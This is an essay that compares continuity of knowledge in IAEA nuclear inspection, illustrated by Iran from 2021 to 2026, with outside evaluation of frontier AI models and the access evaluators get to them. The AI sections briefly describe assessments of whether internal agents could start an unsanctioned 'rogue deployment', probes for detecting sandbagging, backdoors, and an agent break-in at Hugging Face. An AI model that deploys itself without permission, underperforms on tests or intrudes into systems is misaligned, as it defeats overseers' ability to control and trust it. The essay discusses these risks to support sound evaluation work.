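# Continuity of Knowledge in Independent AI Evaluation: What Is Lost When Access to Frontier Models Is Interrupted

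## Who checks frontier AI models, and who checks nuclear material

In nuclear inspection, continuity of knowledge is an unbroken, authenticated record that lets an inspector rely on an earlier verification without repeating it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses such records when it checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. It lost records of this kind in Iran and North Korea after their governments restricted or ended its access. The handful of outside organisations that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities now have a related problem. In 2026, several of them lost access to a developer's models or could not get it.

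### The organisations that test AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Developers produce many checkpoints before they release one. They also often use models inside the company, to write code or run experiments, before releasing them or without ever releasing them. This is called internal deployment. An independent evaluator is a private or governmental body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims about it.

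METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free access to their models. Apollo Research tests models for deception and related behaviour. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, builds benchmarks, including MirrorCode, which it made with METR. MirrorCode requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing the source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can finish tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks.

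Two governments run their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models since November 2023, and for its first two years it shared the results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview in December 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 staff, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and that they found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

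The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that the new agreements cover testing before and after release, and that developers may hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed.

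Most private testing has taken place around a model's release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders who want to test a closed model before release need the developer to give them access.

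Testing at release also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checks on the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problems arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the worst risks appear during internal deployment, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

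METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released, which makes it the closest thing AI has had to a routine inspection. An interruption would do much more damage to a series of assessments like this than to a one-off test.

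Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a paper from the developers' industry body, distinguishes three kinds of assessment: confirming the developer's tests, applying different methods to the same question, and lending expertise the developer lacks. In a review of the first kind, METR (2026) found in May 2026 that Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence.

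The published report also often leaves out some of what the evaluator saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, but anyone who later wants to check the conclusions would still need the private record, so it matters who holds it and for how long.

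### What "access" means

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to give evaluators and companies a common vocabulary by splitting access into three aspects: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has.

Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the output, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or the ability to train the model further. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer)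 and the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights. Evaluators can also receive information about the training data, deployment settings, safeguards and the developer's own test results. This information can be as limited as a yes-or-no statement. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

From these aspects the paper builds three access levels.

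| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, outputs and chains of thought; checkpoints from training; versions without harmlessness training; safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, description of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, word probabilities, filter responses | Adds tool and sampling settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
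| AL3 | All of AL2, plus full activations and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Before release, an evaluator with AL1 access can ask dangerous questions of a version of the model that was never trained to refuse them. Someone with only the public product gets a refusal and cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer.

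At AL2, an evaluator can train the model on specialist material and then test it again. This is a strong form of elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and training to bring out the most a model can do. With prompts alone, a low score may only mean that the evaluator prompted badly. At AL3, an evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to look for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A sandbagging model's answers can look identical to a weak model's, and AL2 does not include access to the activations that might distinguish the two.

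Practice in early 2026 was well short of this. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while even the lowest level requires at least four times as long. Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they thought AL2 "clearly within reach". Their assessment relied on public information, and they acknowledged that companies may have given more access in private. It also predates October 2026, when Anthropic began giving a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access".

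Developers have reasons to restrict outside access, since word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture and supervising outsiders takes staff time. The paper argues that technical and legal safeguards can probably contain both problems. It also found that the three aspects do not substitute for one another. For example, a full description of the training data will not expose a backdoor that only white-box methods can find.

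The paper notes that a model may change a good deal during a 20-day evaluation, so that the version an evaluator tested differs from the one the public gets. It also notes that independent replication needs stable access, meaning that the evaluator can still use the same model after newer ones have replaced it. An evaluation result applies to a particular checkpoint, and it becomes less informative about a developer's current systems as newer checkpoints replace that one.

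### The nuclear inspectorate

Nuclear weapons require highly enriched uranium or plutonium. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, an isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant can separate it from the spent fuel.

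Because enrichment plants and reactors also have civilian uses, a state can legally possess nearly everything it needs for a weapon. Outsiders want to know where the material is and what the state is doing with it. At first, exporting countries did the checking themselves, and some sent inspectors to check on the reactors they had sold. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gradually took over this work. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections, which the treaty calls safeguards.

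A state's operators know what is in each plant, so the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them, and inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes the simplest case, the fuel in a reactor. As long as inspectors can confirm that the fuel is still at the facility, they can conclude that the state has not diverted it. Between visits, the IAEA relies on accountancy, seals and cameras.

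The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines diversion broadly. Under the main type of agreement, it includes removing nuclear material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to prove that anyone was building a bomb. According to the glossary, inspection cannot provide absolute assurance, and the agency aims for credible assurance and a risk of early detection high enough to deter diversion.

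The main type is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including, legally, material the state has failed to declare. But inspectors mostly visited declared sites, so they were poorly placed to find undeclared material. Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, and in 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol to give the agency more legal authority. A state that adopts it must also report on things like uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing, and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Roughly, inspectors use the comprehensive agreement to check that a state's declaration is correct, and the protocol to help judge whether it is complete.

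### Treaty and consent

Joining the NPT is voluntary, but a state that joins without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections. If inspectors find a breach, the agency's Director General reports it to the board, which calls on the state to correct it and informs the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises do not have to accept these inspections, but they let the IAEA into facilities they have offered.

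Most AI evaluators have been closer to that exceptional position. The Frontier Model Forum says developers choose when and how deeply to engage outside assessors, and Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often undertake such assessments when no law requires them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial exception, because it asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access.

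METR's pilot with four developers relied heavily on their goodwill. Under its terms, any of them could have left silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its non-public information. METR said that its need for good working relationships influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

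Pressure for firmer terms grew in the autumn of 2026. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked for the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff and for protection against retaliation over unwelcome findings. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed in October, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the OpenAI agreements, all the more because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. A company can usually withdraw access that it gave voluntarily.

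Treaties do not guarantee inspectors continued access either, as Iran and North Korea have shown. If a government bars inspectors for a year, or a developer closes an evaluator's account, and later lets them return, what have they lost in the meantime, and how much of it can they recover?

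## What continuity of knowledge means

The IAEA has about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field. It reports that they verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, and that in 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location. So most of the material has no inspector nearby for most of the year. The agency can still account for it because inspectors measured it earlier and left devices that would show whether anyone had touched it since.

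The 2022 IAEA glossary explains continuity of knowledge through the tools that maintain it. Containment means the structural features of a building, container or piece of equipment that prevent anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance means collecting information through an inspector's observation or recording devices. A seal joins the movable parts of a containment, such as a lid and a body, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the containment.

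Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, cite a more direct definition, "uninterrupted and authentic data or information about nuclear material" that is sufficient for the IAEA to conclude that nobody is diverting the material. An interruption leaves a period in which the inspector could not observe what it had been observing or should have observed. Even an uninterrupted record is worthless if someone forged it. Finch and colleagues add that continuity is an outcome that inspectors must first attain and then maintain.

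Continuity of knowledge is also a legal standard. Comprehensive safeguards agreements require routine inspections of all but the smallest facilities to be intensive enough to maintain continuity of knowledge of the flow and inventory of nuclear material, but no more intensive than that.

### The accounts behind the seals

Seals and cameras support a system of bookkeeping called nuclear material accountancy. An operator divides its plant into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically measures what is there. For each period the books should balance:

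material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and finds 109.5 kg at the end, leaving half a kilogram unaccounted for. Each figure has some measurement error, so the IAEA compares the difference with the expected error. If the combined standard deviation is 0.3 kg, half a kilogram is within two standard deviations of zero and could easily be measurement error. In a plant that handles very large amounts of material, the expected error may be big enough to hide a diversion.

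Accounting is easier when the material stays in separate items, such as fuel assemblies or closed containers. Inspectors can count the items, check their identity numbers and confirm that they are intact.

Richter (2021), in *Containment and Surveillance*, reads the legal texts as treating seals and cameras as a supplement to accountancy. Richter argues that these tools have become more important in practice because much of the world's nuclear material now sits in heavily shielded pipes or in thick casks that nobody plans to open for a stocktake. Inspectors cannot readily remeasure this material, so they depend on the record of what has happened since the last measurement.

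### One container, from measurement to the next visit

An operator might declare that a steel container in its store holds 1.6 kg of plutonium as oxide powder. An inspector checks the container's number, weighs the container and measures its radiation. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts the uncertainty of such non-destructive methods at 1 to 10 percent. Laboratory analysis of a sample reduces this to between 0.1 and 1 percent. If the result agrees with the operator's figure, the inspector has verified the container as of that date. Once inspectors have verified everything in the store, they have a baseline, a complete record against which they can measure later changes.

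The inspector then runs a wire through the container's lid and body and closes the wire with a seal. A passive seal has no electronics and can be used only once. The agency keeps a record of its unique number and markings so that nobody can swap in a copy unnoticed. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, often of optical fibre, and logs each opening and closing. A broken passive seal shows only that it broke sometime since the last visit, not whether it broke by accident or because someone opened the container. An active seal also records the date and time, which can narrow an uncertainty of three months to a few minutes.

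The next measure is a camera covering the store. Inspectors set the interval between pictures short enough that nobody should be able to carry a container through the field of view between two frames. Many facilities also have unattended monitoring systems, which take measurements continuously with no inspector present. The Canadian CANDU reactor, for instance, takes on new fuel while it is running, and inspectors cannot reach the used fuel until it arrives in a storage bay. Instruments built into the plant count the fuel bundles as they leave the core and again on the way to the bay. Whitlock explains that this provides continuity of knowledge over the inaccessible fuel.

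While the inspector is away, perhaps for three months, the equipment has to produce data that the agency can trust later, even though the inspected party controls the building it stands in. Authentication measures show that the data came from a particular device and that nobody has altered, removed or replaced it. For digital data, these measures are mostly cryptographic. Encryption is a separate measure that stops outsiders from reading the data.

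The agency also needs to know that the equipment was working. A seal log that shows no openings may mean that nobody opened the seal or that its electronics failed. State-of-health data, such as records of malfunctions and signs of tampering, lets inspectors tell which happened. Where the state permits remote transmission, the agency can receive this data regularly and send someone to repair a failing device in time to prevent or shorten a gap in monitoring.

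When inspectors return, they examine the seal, the wire and the container, since an intact seal means little if someone has cut through the bottom of the can. They remove the common metal seals to verify them, often at headquarters in Vienna. The check finds either evidence of tampering or none. Someone must also review the camera's pictures.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary describes three possible results. A result is acceptable if the device worked as specified, its data confirm the operator's declarations and there is no evidence of tampering. A broken seal or a lighting failure can make the result not acceptable, and the agency then has to follow up. Normal work that the operator declared in advance may make it inconclusive.

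If the result is acceptable, the inspector does not have to measure the plutonium again. The agency continues to accept the figure of 1.6 kg, although nobody has checked it since the previous visit. It uses the old measurement and a good record of the time since to infer that the plutonium is still there.

### Why some material gets two independent measures

Reactor operators keep used, or spent, fuel under water for years. Inspectors usually monitor it with cameras above the pool and seals on the gates and exits. Benz, Tanner and colleagues (2016) point out in *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge of Spent Fuel Pools* that the cameras need light. If the building loses its lighting, the IAEA may lose continuity of knowledge over the whole pool, and it cannot simply rely on the host's back-up power. Inspectors might then have to re-measure and re-identify a statistical sample of the fuel assemblies,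 which is slow and expensive.

Where re-measurement is difficult, the agency therefore normally uses dual measures, which are two independent devices on every plausible diversion route, chosen so that no single failure or act of tampering would defeat both. A camera and a seal could meet this test, but two cameras that rely on the same lamps would not. In *Redundant and independent containment and surveillance systems*, Drayer, Sonnier and colleagues proposed this approach for material that is hard to reach and for very large inventories, but left the inspectorate to decide how much equipment is enough.

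Underground disposal is the extreme case, because inspectors cannot feasibly remeasure spent fuel once an operator has closed the repository. Finch and colleagues conclude that inspectors must therefore rely on continuity of knowledge more than ever before, from the last measurement through packing, transport and burial. They recommend several independent measures at every access point.

### Access, transparency and compliance

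Access means that inspectors are allowed in. The inspector in the example was away from the store for three months but kept continuity throughout. An inspector who returns after a year in which no device was working has access again, but the record has a year-long gap.

Transparency, in the sense of reporting, can also exist without continuity of knowledge. At some fuel plants, the operator reports receipts, shipments and work in progress every day to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can compare these reports with what they find, but until they do, the agency has only the operator's word. A seal provides evidence that does not depend on the operator's account.

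A loss of continuity is distinct from a finding of non-compliance, which is a judgement that a state has violated its safeguards agreement. A power cut can end continuity without anyone breaking a rule. A state can also violate its agreement by building an unreported facility while every seal in its declared stores remains intact. The two can overlap, however. For example, a state has to send the IAEA a special report if containment changes unexpectedly, and the IAEA treats a refusal of access it is entitled to as a possible anomaly.

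The 2022 glossary defines an anomaly as an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that restricts the agency's ability to reach a conclusion about a state. It lists evidence of seal tampering as one such condition. A forklift or an emergency can also break a seal. The glossary states that this kind of anomaly does not necessarily mean that material is missing, and that verifying the material itself ultimately resolves it. In the example, the inspector would reopen the question of the 1.6 kg and measure the container.

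### How much to measure again

Re-verification means measuring again, after a gap, what inspectors had verified before it. One container is quick to deal with. If the camera and seals have failed across a store of 100 such containers, measuring all of them may take too long, so inspectors measure a random sample. The IAEA's basic formula for the size of the sample is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up to a whole number.

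N is the number of containers. D is the smallest number a diverter would have to falsify to obtain the amount the agency is worried about. For plutonium that amount is usually 8 kg, roughly the quantity at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb. With 1.6 kg in each container, the diverter needs to empty five, so D is 5. β is the chance of missing all five that the inspector will accept.

If the inspector measures n of N containers, the probability of missing any particular falsified one is 1 − n/N. The probability of missing all D falsified containers is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

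With β at 5 percent, the fifth root of 0.05 is about 0.549. One minus that is 0.451, and multiplying by 100 gives 45.1, so the inspector must measure 46 containers. (The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation puts the chance of missing all five with 46 measurements at 4.2 percent.) The agency's common verification levels are less strict than this:

| Chance of selecting at least one of the five | β | Containers to measure out of 100 |
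|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (low) | 0.80 | 5 |
| 50 percent (medium) | 0.50 | 13 |
| 90 percent (high) | 0.10 | 37 |
| 95 percent | 0.05 | 46 |

The required sample grows in proportion to the number of containers. If five of 1,000 containers were falsified, the inspector would need to measure 451 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. An intact seal on each container would have made nearly all of those measurements unnecessary.

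The formula also assumes that an inspector who measures a falsified container will recognise it, which is reasonable if the container is empty. But a diverter could instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 containers, which also adds up to 8 kg. Every container would then be short by 5 percent, and a non-destructive measurement with an uncertainty of up to 10 percent could easily miss that. Inspectors therefore use methods of different precision on different parts of a sample and send some material to a laboratory. The 95 percent chance of detection also applies only if someone has emptied five or more containers. If they had emptied just one, a sample of 46 would have a 46 percent chance of including it.

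If all 46 measurements agree with the books, the agency can again make a well-supported statement about what is in the store. It can put on new seals, and continuity restarts from that day.

The sample cannot restore the record of the gap, because inspectors draw it from the containers that are there when they return. Suppose the plant next door processed extra material during the gap, filled ten more containers and shipped them somewhere else. Those ten are not among the 100, so inspectors would miss them even if they measured everything in the room. The accounts have the same weakness, because inspectors can measure the closing stock after a gap but cannot go back and measure what was added or removed during it.

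A container that is full when inspectors measure it may have been emptied earlier. One concealment method in the 2022 glossary is borrowing, in which a state moves material from one facility to another so that inspectors count it twice. If someone opened the container in May, used the plutonium to cover a shortage at another site during an inspection there, and returned it in June, a measurement in July would find exactly 1.6 kg. The measurement would correctly show that this container isn't short, but it wouldn't reveal the shortage at the other site.

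### Claims about the present, the past and absence

What inspectors lose in a gap depends on the kind of claim they want to make afterwards. A claim about the present might be that this container holds 1.6 kg of plutonium today. A claim about the past might be that the operator moved the container in May. A claim of absence is that something did not happen during a period, for example that nobody opened the container between April and July.

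Inspectors can support a claim about the present at any time if the item still exists and they can get to it. A claim about the past requires a record from the time or traces that have survived. Working out what happened from records, traces and testimony is called reconstruction. For example, dust on a surface can reveal what kind of nuclear material someone once handled there.

A claim that something did not happen is usually the hardest to support, because the evidence has to cover the whole period and every way it could have happened. One photograph of the container leaving the store would refute the claim that it never left. To support that claim, inspectors need a camera that works for all three months and some way to monitor the back door. Even when inspections are running normally, the IAEA's most favourable conclusion about a whole state rests on finding "no indications" of diversion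 or undeclared activity.

An intact seal on a container that nobody has ever measured supports the claim that nobody has opened the container since the inspector sealed it, but no claim about the contents, which could be plutonium or sand. By the standard of Finch and colleagues, the inspector has not yet attained the knowledge that the seal is supposed to maintain.

The IAEA nevertheless uses seals in this way, to "freeze" material until inspectors can measure it. This makes sense because a seal lets a measurement support claims about earlier times as well as later ones, though only as far back as the day of sealing. If the inspector opens the container a year later and finds 1.6 kg, then 1.6 kg was there on the day of sealing too, provided the seal and the container are sound. A cryptographic commitment to an AI model's checkpoint, a short digital fingerprint that an outsider holds before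 anyone has tested the model, could serve a similar purpose.

The other difficult case is when a camera has recorded everything but no inspector has seen the images. Reviewing surveillance has always taken effort. Richter recounts that inspectors sometimes developed film in their hotel bathtubs, and a modern system can still produce many thousands of images. Until someone reviews them, the agency knows no more about the store than it would without a camera, and cannot tell whether the containers have moved.

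Still, an unread recording is much more useful than no recording. If it is complete and authentic, and inspectors eventually get it, they can use it to support claims about what did or did not happen that no new measurement could support. Until then, its value depends on who holds it and whether the camera kept working. However, the IAEA estimates that a state with everything prepared could turn pure plutonium oxide into metal weapon components in one to three weeks, so pictures that inspectors first see after a year may establish what happened but cannot provide early warning. From 2021, cameras in Iran recorded for the IAEA while its inspectors had no access to the recordings.

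## Recording without access, then no recording: Iran from 2021 to 2026

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its nuclear programme. The deal also let the IAEA monitor much more than the nuclear material covered by Iran's safeguards agreement. Inspectors could follow the manufacture of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They could also follow the production of heavy water, which some reactors need, and of uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from mined ore. Iran also began applying the Additional Protocol, though it never ratified it.

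President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began dropping its commitments one by one. Its parliament then passed a law, the "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions", that ended all inspections beyond those required by the safeguards agreement. Iran told the agency that the extra monitoring would stop on 23 February 2021.

### A recorder that inspectors could not open

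Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, warned Tehran on 11 February that the agency might later be unable "to recover the knowledge necessary to resume such a verification role", according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Diplomats still hoped to revive the deal. If they succeeded, inspectors would have to check Iran's declared stock of centrifuges, which would require knowing how many it had built in the meantime.

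Two days before the deadline, Grossi and Iran's atomic energy organisation agreed on a temporary understanding compatible with the new law. The agency's equipment would continue recording for up to three months, and Iran would hold the recordings. Murphy (2021) reported in *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire* that the agency described this arrangement as a "black-box-type system". The Arms Control Association noted that the parties did not publish the annex containing the details.

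From 23 February the agency received no data from its online enrichment monitors, its electronic seals or the cameras monitoring stored centrifuges. It could fill in the record later only if Iran kept the data, the two sides renewed the terms and someone maintained the equipment.

All three were in doubt by the summer. The understanding ran out on 24 May 2021, and Grossi obtained one more month. In a letter of 28 May, Iran said it had decided not to extend the understanding but also "not to erase the recorded data" for up to a month, so it evidently regarded erasure as its own choice. When that month ended on 24 June, Iran did not reply to Grossi's letters. The IAEA had only informal indications from Iranian officials that the equipment was still running.

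The agency's standard practice is to go no more than three months without servicing equipment that does not regularly transmit data to Vienna. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021), a research group in Washington, explained that memory cards and batteries need replacing. The three months ended around 24 August without a visit. On 7 September the agency told its board that its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined".

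Grossi flew to Tehran and on 12 September reached an agreement with Mohammad Eslami, the new head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. The IAEA reported that day that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both organisations. Inspectors did the work between 20 and 22 September, almost four months after they had last been able to check that the equipment was working. According to the Arms Control Association, Grossi said the agreement was meant to "allow time for diplomacy" and was no "permanent solution".

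### The workshop at Karaj

Inspectors serviced every necessary location except a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows. The rotor is the part of a centrifuge that spins, and bellows are the flexible joints between sections of a long rotor. Four IAEA cameras monitored the workshop until apparent sabotage damaged it on 23 June 2021. Iran then took the cameras down.

The agency asked to see the cameras on 9 July and again on 12 August. On 4 September Iran showed them to inspectors, who found one destroyed, one badly damaged and two apparently intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were not among the remains. The agency asked Iran to find them and explain why they were missing.

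Later that month Iran refused to let inspectors install new cameras. Euronews (2021) reported that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the site was still under security and judicial investigation, so the September agreement covered only "identified equipment". The IAEA said the refusal was contrary to the agreed terms. Inspectors who arrived on 26 September could not install cameras or confirm that production had not restarted.

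The camera record at Karaj has two gaps. The first covers the period before the incident, when the camera was working. The missing storage medium should have held those pictures, so a record may have existed and then disappeared. The second gap came after the incident, when nobody was recording. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) dates it from June 2021 to January 2022 and doubts that the agency could now establish whether Iran diverted centrifuge parts during that time. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* said the gap would feed speculation that Iran had something to hide. The gap also harms Iran if it diverted nothing, because there are no pictures that could have shown this.

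### June 2022

The recordings under the 2021 arrangement end on 8 June 2022. After months of deadlocked talks on restoring the deal, Iran had the agency's extra equipment removed, including 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor, which measures the share of uranium-235 in the gas flowing through a plant's pipes. Grossi said diplomats had three to four weeks before the loss became "a fatal blow" to the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). He warned that Iran could now make centrifuges and move them to unknown locations.

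On 9 June inspectors took down the cameras at the Tehran Research Centre and at two centrifuge workshops in Isfahan, and stored them with their data at the same sites under agency seals. The IAEA told its board that, even if Iran returned fully to the deal, the agency could no longer expect "full confidence" that Iran would have declared all the centrifuges, ore concentrate and heavy water made since February 2021.

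The agency had no access to the records made in the nearly 16 months before June 2022, and no records of this kind have been made since.

The IAEA's assessments became bleaker with time. In September 2022 it wrote that "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming the inventories of centrifuges and heavy water, even if Iran handed over complete records and the sealed recordings proved accurate. Three years later, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge, and would not be able to restore it, over how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made and still held, and over its output and stocks of heavy water and ore concentrate.

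Inspectors verified that Iran had 131.4 tonnes of heavy water on 15 February 2021. Its plant can make up to 20 tonnes a year, and satellite pictures indicated that it kept operating, so it could have added more than 80 tonnes by June 2025. Iran also draws on the stock for exports and research, which took 5.4 and 2.2 tonnes in the last quarter that inspectors monitored. An inspector who returned could measure what is in the tanks, but would have no independent figures for production, exports or use to check it against.

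### Why knowledge of the uranium lasted longer

Inspectors went on measuring Iran's enriched uranium for three more years, partly because this work had a separate legal basis. The monitoring of centrifuge workshops, heavy water and ore concentrate came from the 2015 deal, whereas inspection of enriched uranium came from the safeguards agreement, which Iran promised in February 2021 to keep implementing in full. Inspectors therefore kept regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, though no longer daily access on request.

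The other reason was physical. Enriched uranium leaves the plant as uranium hexafluoride, in cylinders that inspectors can still weigh and sample weeks after they were filled. But if a rotor tube leaves a workshop while no camera is running, inspectors may never see it.

Even so, the inspectors' knowledge became less precise. Without the online monitors, they could verify enriched uranium only after the operator had removed it from the process, and a plant's whole inventory only at its annual stocktake. Between stocktakes, the agency published estimates that combined Iran's figures with the agency's own checks and were good enough to track a very large change.

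| Uranium held as hexafluoride, by enrichment | 30 August 2021 | 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 503.8 kg | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 1,774.8 kg | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20 percent | 84.3 kg | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60 percent | 10.0 kg | 440.9 kg |
| Total | 2,372.9 kg | 9,040.5 kg |

Inspectors could also count the centrifuges installed at these plants, more than 20,000 by June 2025, but they had no figure for machines in storage or elsewhere.

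### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing years of poor cooperation over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. The agency had stopped inspections when the attacks began, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors. On 2 July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency.

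The agency's measurements were unusually recent when the gap began. Inspectors had been at Fordow on 10 June and at the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June. The agency put Iran's total enriched uranium on 13 June at 9,874.9 kg, including 834.4 kg in forms other than hexafluoride. It had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent and estimated the other 8 kg. By the agency's measure, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

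The agency no longer knew where the material was or whether it had survived. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts Grossi's reply that Iran must declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility. Iran has still not reported what happened to the uranium at the bombed sites.

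The agency described this loss differently from the losses of 2022. In September 2025 it wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the current inventories of nuclear material and that this "urgently needs to be addressed", but it did not say that the knowledge could never be restored. Delay still matters because the agency aims to be able to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, and by December 2026 it had gone almost 18 months without access to Iran's stock.

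The IAEA had no baseline for the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had also been attacked, but did not say whether it had contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or condition.

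### A partial return and a second war

Inspectors regained some access in late August 2025, when they returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement on how inspections would resume, under which Iran was to report on the bombed facilities "at the earliest possible time". The IAEA inspected several undamaged sites that autumn, though Iran turned down some planned visits.

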